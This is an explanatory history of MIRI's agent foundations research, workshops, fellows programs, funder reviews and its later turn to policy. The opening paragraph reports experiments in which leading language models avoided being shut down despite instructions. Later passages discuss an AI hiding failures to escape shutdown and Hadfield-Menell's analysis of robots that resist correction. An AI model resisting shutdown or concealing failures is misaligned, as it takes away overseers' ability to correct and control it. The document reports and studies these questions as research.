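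Thorstad is also unconvinced by experiments. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models always complied once the instructions explained how to do so. Thorstad adds that nothing harmful was at stake. These results concern language models from 2025 and are weak evidence about the ideal utility maximisers in "Corrigibility", whose incentives follow from the mathematics.

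Elliott Thornley published a more general theorem in 2024. It assumes only that the agent's preferences meet some conditions weaker than maximising expected utility. If such an agent prefers what it expects to happen when the button is not pressed, it will reliably try to prevent a press. One of the conditions is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has tampered with the button, and Thorstad points out that some natural solutions reject this. An agent's preferences may also depend on what people ask of it. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that would rather eat the disgusting thing it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. This is a fair model of obedience, but the second requirement in "Corrigibility" is stricter, since a dog that drops things on command may still learn to eat them out of sight.

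### How logical induction works

Bourgon thought MIRI's most important research advance of 2015 was probably splitting logical uncertainty into two subproblems: respecting known logical relations and learning from patterns. MIRI found an algorithm for each, but the algorithms seemed incompatible.

Garrabrant had turned the second subproblem into a precise challenge called the Benford test. The test uses claims such as that a particular enormous number begins with a 1. Nobody could compute the number in time to check, but in many sequences about 30% of the numbers begin with a 1, a regularity known as Benford's law. When the first digits follow no pattern that a fast program could detect, an algorithm passes if its probabilities for such claims settle at about 30%.

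In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues solved both subproblems together by treating probabilities as prices. Each logical claim has a share that is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 40% means anyone can buy or sell the share for 40 cents. Each day the prices change and a slow deductive process proves more theorems. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed limit while its possible profits grow without limit. The prices form a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader can exploit them. "Efficiently computable" means the time needed to compute each day's trades grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

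Suppose the market prices "this program prints 3" at 70 cents and "this program prints 7" at 60 cents, although the program can print only one number. A trader who sells one share of each collects $1.30 and owes at most $1. If the market kept making such mistakes, the trader's profits would have no limit.

A different trader can profit when prices don't reflect a pattern. If shares in "this digit of pi is a 7" keep selling for 30 cents, a trader who sells them will gain about 20 cents a share on average, because about one digit in ten is a 7. To keep both traders from profiting, the prices have to reflect both kinds of reasoning correctly in the long run.

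The algorithm goes through a list of all the efficient traders, adding more of them each day to a single "supertrader" that combines their trades. It then looks for prices at which the supertrader would make no trades, and uses those prices as the day's probabilities.

Trades and prices depend on each other, so suitable prices may not exist. For example, suppose traders buy the claim "the price of this claim today is below 50 cents" whenever its price is below 50 cents and sell it otherwise. No price will satisfy them. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change with the price without sudden jumps, which guarantees that suitable prices exist.

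Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor's probabilities become logically consistent in the limit, and that it learns many patterns long before it could check the individual cases, such as that a program's outputs always fall within a certain range. It also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones, which matters for Vingean reflection because the Löbian obstacle rules out such trust for systems that rely on proof.

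Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It searches by brute force through every efficient method of finding patterns, and nobody can direct it to work on a particular question. Most of the guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. They also had no guarantee that the algorithm would give sensible answers about what would follow if a false mathematical claim were true, so it did not solve the problem of logical counterfactuals.

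### Where logical induction came from

According to Garrabrant's *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, the work began well before any contact with MIRI. In December 2013 Garrabrant described an idea about logical probabilities to Abram Demski, whom Garrabrant knew only as a smart person from a local meetup. Demski turned out to be almost the only other person working on the same problem. Garrabrant had still not applied to a workshop, "because I was dumb", when the two started a MIRIx group in Los Angeles the following April.

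The two visited MIRI in August 2014 and talked about logical uncertainty with Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Christiano, including what probability to give to a very late digit being 0. Soon afterwards Garrabrant proposed the Benford test to the Los Angeles group, whose members tried for about six months without finding an algorithm that passed. In March 2015 Garrabrant found an ugly one that did, and became a MIRI contractor to write it up.

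Garrabrant did not attend a workshop until May 2015, and its subject was decision theory. The history credits the workshop only with setting aside time to write posts for MIRI's research forum, which Garrabrant then did regularly to stay motivated. Around the same time, Garrabrant noticed that the algorithm might never settle on a probability for any single claim, and set out to solve both subproblems at once. The history does not connect this decision to anything said at the workshop.

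At the summer fellows program in July, Garrabrant took what the history calls the first noticeable step towards combining the two, by defining a stronger kind of consistency to aim for. Fallenstein later found a method that achieved it. Garrabrant joined MIRI full time in December. The main idea came in February 2016, when he realised on the way to work that both subproblems were special cases of a single requirement, that no gambler with limited starting money should be able to win without limit. Jessica Taylor pointed out that smooth betting strategies would make this achievable, and by the end of the day they had shown that it worked.

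This is one person's recollection, and people remember a moment of insight better than the conversations that led to it. But the dates support his account. Neither of the 2015 workshops on logical uncertainty seems to have played much part. Of the paper's five authors, only Soares was at either of them. MIRI lists one post from the August workshop, "What's logical coherence for anyway?", and Garrabrant mentions neither the post nor the workshop in his history. Five days after that workshop ended, Garrabrant (2015) was still proposing a tentative definition of the kind of consistency needed, in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*. All five authors attended the August 2016 workshop, but it came too late to contribute, since Critch's slides on *Logical Induction* are dated 6 August, six days before it began.

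The earlier *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (2016) has seven authors, four of whom attended a workshop in 2015. Garrabrant and Evan Lloyd went in early May, and Demski and Siddharth Bhaskar in late June. But all four were at universities in Los Angeles, and Garrabrant had found the algorithm in March. It is more likely that the Los Angeles group led to the invitations than that the workshops led to the paper.

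The acknowledgements in "Logical Induction" fit this account. Garrabrant and colleagues thank the attendees of the summer fellows program and three MIRIx groups, including the one in Los Angeles, but not the workshops. Still, eleven of the thirteen people they thank by name for comments and discussions appear on at least one workshop list from 2016 or earlier. Three of the eleven were MIRI staff, but the others include Leike, Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy. The workshops may therefore have helped the paper indirectly, by increasing the number of people who could comment on it.

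One result that "Logical Induction" cites does seem to come from a workshop, although an earlier one. Will Sawin and Demski showed in 2013 that no computable reasoner that meets some modest requirements can also approach certainty about true general laws as it sees more confirming cases. "Logical Induction" cites the proof to explain why its algorithm does not aim for this, though it would be a natural goal. MIRI describes a proof along these lines as the main result of its July 2013 workshop, which Sawin and Demski both attended.

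## Did the workshops bring in researchers, and did fellows programs replace them?

MIRI hoped to find future colleagues at its workshops and credited them with several hires. The best evidence for this comes from the 2013 workshops. The people MIRI singled out in 2015 were already working with it, and the summer fellows program probably did more than the workshops to bring them closer to MIRI. The program did not replace the research workshops, though it probably replaced the introductory ones.

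### Hires

In its mid-2014 plan, MIRI wrote that workshops had allowed it to recruit its two new researchers that year, Fallenstein and Soares. This is plausible, since both had attended workshops before they joined the staff in April 2014. But they were hired before the seventeen workshops that began in May 2014, so their recruitment is not evidence that those workshops brought in researchers.

Reviewing 2015, Malo Bourgon wrote that the six introductory workshops and the first fellows program "directly resulted" in job offers to Scott Garrabrant and Mihály Bárász. Both already had ties to MIRI. Garrabrant was a MIRI contractor before his first workshop, and then a paid research associate until he joined full time. Bárász had attended the veterans' workshop in May 2014. Andrew Critch's abstract for MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)* (2016) also cites 2014 work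 by Patrick LaVictoire, Bárász and others on how programs that can read each other's code might cooperate.

Bárász is on none of the six attendee lists from summer 2015. If one of that summer's events led to the offer, it was presumably the fellows program. The same may be true of Garrabrant, because MIRI later credited the 2015 fellows program alone with identifying one full-time and two part-time researchers. Of the four full-time researchers MIRI hired in 2015, Garrabrant is the most likely to be the one it meant. LaVictoire had started in March, before the program. Jessica Taylor and Critch started in August and September, but they were probably the two researchers who, according to MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), had already signed on by July.

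The workshops may still have helped in ways that MIRI did not claim. LaVictoire had attended at least two before MIRI hired him. Abram Demski attended in 2013 and again in June 2015, and MIRI (2016) announced in September 2016 that he had accepted a research fellowship. Repeated meetings could have led to a hire even if no single event did. But Demski also knew MIRI through the MIRIx group in Los Angeles, so he might well have joined anyway. MIRI does not seem to have compared attendees with equally promising applicants who never came, which would be one way to find out how much the workshops mattered.

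### What attendees did later

Several attendees went on to prominent work. Soares was MIRI's president by October 2026, when Gioino (2026) profiled him in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*. Demski was still publishing on tiling agents in 2025. Paul Christiano, whom MIRI called a frequent workshop participant, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Jan Leike, a guest in summer 2015, co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company set up in 2023 to solve the alignment problem within four years. MIRI reported Christiano's appointment and Leike's departure from OpenAI in a 2024 newsletter.

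Their attendance does not show that the workshops caused any of this. MIRI invited people who already cared about these problems and were good at mathematics, so they were likely to do well in the field without its help.

Leike's case is the most suggestive, because he soon wrote a paper with two MIRI researchers, Taylor and Fallenstein, on the "grain of truth" problem in game theory. A player learning about an opponent starts with a range of strategies the opponent might be using. To learn reliably, the player must give the opponent's real strategy some probability from the start. But if the opponent is reasoning about the player in the same way, its strategy tends to fall outside that range. Leike and his co-authors found a large class of strategies that avoids this problem, using reflective oracles, which are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult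 the device. Bourgon reports the result without linking it to a workshop, and Leike was already studying the theory of learning agents, so the workshop may have given him collaborators rather than an interest in the subject.

### The fellows programs

The first MIRI Summer Fellows program took place over three weeks in July 2015. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches techniques for better reasoning, ran it for MIRI. The program had no formal entry requirements, but applicants had an interview, and the organisers looked for both mathematical knowledge and aptitude. It was free to those invited, with travel money for people in exceptional financial need.

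One organiser called the program "a last-minute idea", and it would go ahead only if at least fourteen good participants could come. When a reader pointed out that most people had probably made their summer plans, the organiser replied that they had considered waiting a year but went ahead because many more people with a strong mathematical background had become interested in AI risk. The organiser thought such a program would have been impossible to plan even a year earlier.

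The second program, in June 2016, lasted sixteen days and had fourteen participants, ranging from undergraduates to startup founders and assistant professors. They began with a four-day CFAR retreat, followed by a two-day course on MIRI's research agenda. They then spent three days working together on research problems, and MIRI compared this part to one of its research workshops. The last three days included forecasting practice and individual conversations with MIRI's researchers.

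By the fifth program, in August 2019, the planning was less hurried. Applications closed in March, and finalists had interviews in April. Participants spent two weeks at CFAR's venue in Bodega Bay, California, and had to keep that time free of other commitments. CFAR and MIRI gave the program four aims, only one of which was to make progress on research questions. The other three were to understand one's own biases, to notice gaps in one's reasoning, and to learn where leading AI researchers disagreed and why.

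CFAR and MIRI also ran the AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops, which lasted five days and were held about every two months. The fellows program had more mathematics and less computer science than these workshops, and was aimed more at people interested in "embedded agency", the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Embedded agency overlaps heavily with agent foundations.

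A research workshop usually lasted three days and had little room for general training. MIRI invited people to these workshops mainly for what they could contribute to a few problems, whereas it chose fellows partly for what they might learn to do.

### Did one replace the other?

MIRI kept running workshops after its fellows programs began. When the first program started, MIRI had held four of that summer's six introductory workshops. It said the workshops and the fellows programs were both meant to loosen its "talent bottleneck" by finding more people who could do its kind of research. After its 2016 colloquium series, MIRI said it would run shorter, more focused events, like its earlier workshops. It then held five workshops between August and December, and research workshops continued until 2018.

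MIRI held its last introductory workshop of this period in August 2015, while the fellows program became an annual event. Both were for newcomers, so the longer program probably replaced the shorter one. This is an inference, since MIRI's stated reasons for the fellows program were to train people and find staff. But it would fit MIRI's 2014 conclusion that newcomers needed more time with the problems than a research workshop gave them.

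Fellows programs may also have displaced research workshops by 2019. That February, Open Philanthropy (2019) wrote that MIRI planned to use a new grant for alignment research, a summer fellows program, computer scientist workshops and internships. It did not mention research workshops, although "alignment research" could include them.

### The turn towards machine learning

In May 2016 MIRI announced a second research agenda, on aligning advanced systems that resemble modern machine learning systems. That summer, MIRI (2016) said half of its research team would work on the new agenda and the other half would continue with agent foundations.

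The 22-day colloquium series had fifty or more participants and brought in more outside researchers than any earlier workshop. About fifteen people were present on a typical day. Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, gave the first of the seventeen talks.

The talks covered the same four topics as the workshops. On transparency, participants discussed whether methods that let a weak computer check a powerful one's proofs could help people check an AI's complicated beliefs. On robustness, MIRI warned that a system that plans ahead may have reason to hide a failure if people would shut it down for failing. The workshop on preference specification was the liveliest. The last topic, agent models and multi-agent dilemmas, included cases such as a widely used spam filter that leads spammers to write different messages.

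In one talk, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of UC Berkeley took a new approach to the shutdown problem from "Corrigibility". He proposed a robot that tries to serve a person's preferences but is unsure what they are. Suppose its plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The robot can expect 0 if it goes ahead regardless, but 5 if it lets the person decide, because a rational person will stop the plan only if it is bad. The robot therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch.

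This reason disappears when the robot is certain. If it is sure that the plan is worth 10 and thinks the person has a 10% chance of stopping it by mistake, leaving the decision to the person is worth 9. Hadfield-Menell's analysis showed that a robot with no uncertainty about human preferences will either resist correction or be useless, even if the person is only slightly irrational.

Some participants also built small test environments for OpenAI Gym, a collection of tasks for training AI agents, to illustrate problems such as whether people can interrupt an agent. MIRI said the series had started some new collaborations, but attendees would have liked more structure.

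Three workshops on machine learning and AI safety followed. Their subjects included mild optimisation (getting a system to do a task well without going to extremes) and the failures of proxy goals (measurable stand-ins for the real goal).

### What outside reviewers thought of the research

The most thorough outside assessment came from Open Philanthropy, which published its reasons for a grant to MIRI in September 2016. It had asked MIRI for five of its best results from the previous eighteen months. Open Philanthropy wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute, so at its request the selection favoured newer staff. All five results belonged to the agent foundations agenda, and four were about logical uncertainty. The fifth was Fallenstein and Kumar's "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL".

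Four of the results existed as papers or drafts, and two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers reviewed each. The advisers were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Open Philanthropy also commissioned outside reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The remaining result, logical induction, was still confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a program officer, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about a hundred hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

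The reviewers generally found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy wrote in summary that an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might have produced as much in one to three years. Its advisers thought a supervised student would have done substantially more. Most of them also doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial to making AI safe. They agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within twenty years. Deep learning now looks by far the most likely route to transformative AI, since every leading AI system in 2026 is based on it.

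Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was the main exception. Its outside reviewer guessed in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) that only about twenty people in the world had the background to begin such a project. The reviewer's main reservation was that Fallenstein and Kumar had not yet tried their method on a real program that updates itself. One of the advisers thought it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but was not excited about it as safety research. This adviser expected AI systems to rely mostly on rules of thumb instead of proofs.

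Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, after deciding against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. It was unsure of its verdict because few people were qualified to judge the work and MIRI had studied the subject for years when hardly anyone else did. It also hoped that supporting MIRI would increase the number of safety researchers and the variety of their approaches. It thought MIRI had already inspired or helped a number of useful researchers, but also that its undiplomatic communication had put mainstream AI researchers off the subject. These remarks concern MIRI as a whole; Open Philanthropy judged papers and did not assess the workshops, which probably produced neither the HOL paper nor logical induction.

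MIRI (2016) replied that the reviews were "generally negative" and that most of the criticisms were reasonable. But it argued that two of the papers had led directly to logical induction, which made them more important than the reviewers could have known. It also said that the reviews mostly matched predictions Soares had sent to Open Philanthropy beforehand.

Soares (2016) gives the predictions in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. He expected a "meh" from most outside reviewers. For "Inductive Coherence", one of the papers behind logical induction, he gave a 20% chance of a good review, 60% of a middling one and 20% of a bad one. For the other, "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", he gave an 8% chance of a good review.

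He predicted the general mood correctly but was less accurate on specifics. He gave the HOL paper a 10% chance of a good outside review, but it got the best one. He also said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws. One reviewer then reported gaps in the main proof of "Asymptotic Convergence" and wrote that the proof as it stood did not establish the paper's results, though the gaps could probably be repaired. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and Taylor published clarifications.

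Soares traced most of the disagreement to two questions. He thought an AI smarter than people would be very hard to align without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and he suspected the advisers were less worried about this. He was also more hopeful than they were that basic research could change which kind of advanced AI came first. Reviews of individual papers could hardly settle either question.

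### Did the funder change its mind?

Open Philanthropy partly revised its view a year later. According to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017), an outstanding machine learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very positively. Open Philanthropy now saw a much stronger case that MIRI's research had a real chance of proving extremely valuable. Its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical on balance, but it granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the grant was meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget, on condition that MIRI could raise the rest elsewhere.

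Open Philanthropy's view of MIRI changed less than the larger grant suggests. In 2016 it had worried that a big grant would look like a strong endorsement, but by 2017 it had made enough other grants in the field to worry less. When it gave MIRI another $2.65 million in 2019, it said that it saw the pros and cons much as before. It gave MIRI a further $7.7 million in 2020.

### What became of the research at MIRI

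MIRI (2024) says it scaled back its alignment research while it reconsidered its strategy in 2021 and 2022. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI announced that its top priority was now to inform the public and change policy. It had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve the alignment problem in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI.

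The Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, left at the end of June 2024. MIRI described this as "parting ways" and praised the team's work, but said that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer expected such research to produce significant results soon enough. MIRI had considered keeping the team as an independent group under its legal umbrella. Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that he had been out of a job for over a month.

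This change does not show that the research was a mistake in 2014, when MIRI expected to have more time. In a discussion of the fundraiser announced by MIRI (2025), one employee, who was giving a personal opinion and had an obvious interest in the answer, called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI.

At the end of 2025, MIRI (2025) still supported a small amount of technical alignment research, but most of its work was on policy and public communication. It also still used fellowships to find staff. *Announcing* (2025), by yams, peterbarnett and colleagues, invited applications for an eight-week program in 2026, this time on AI governance.
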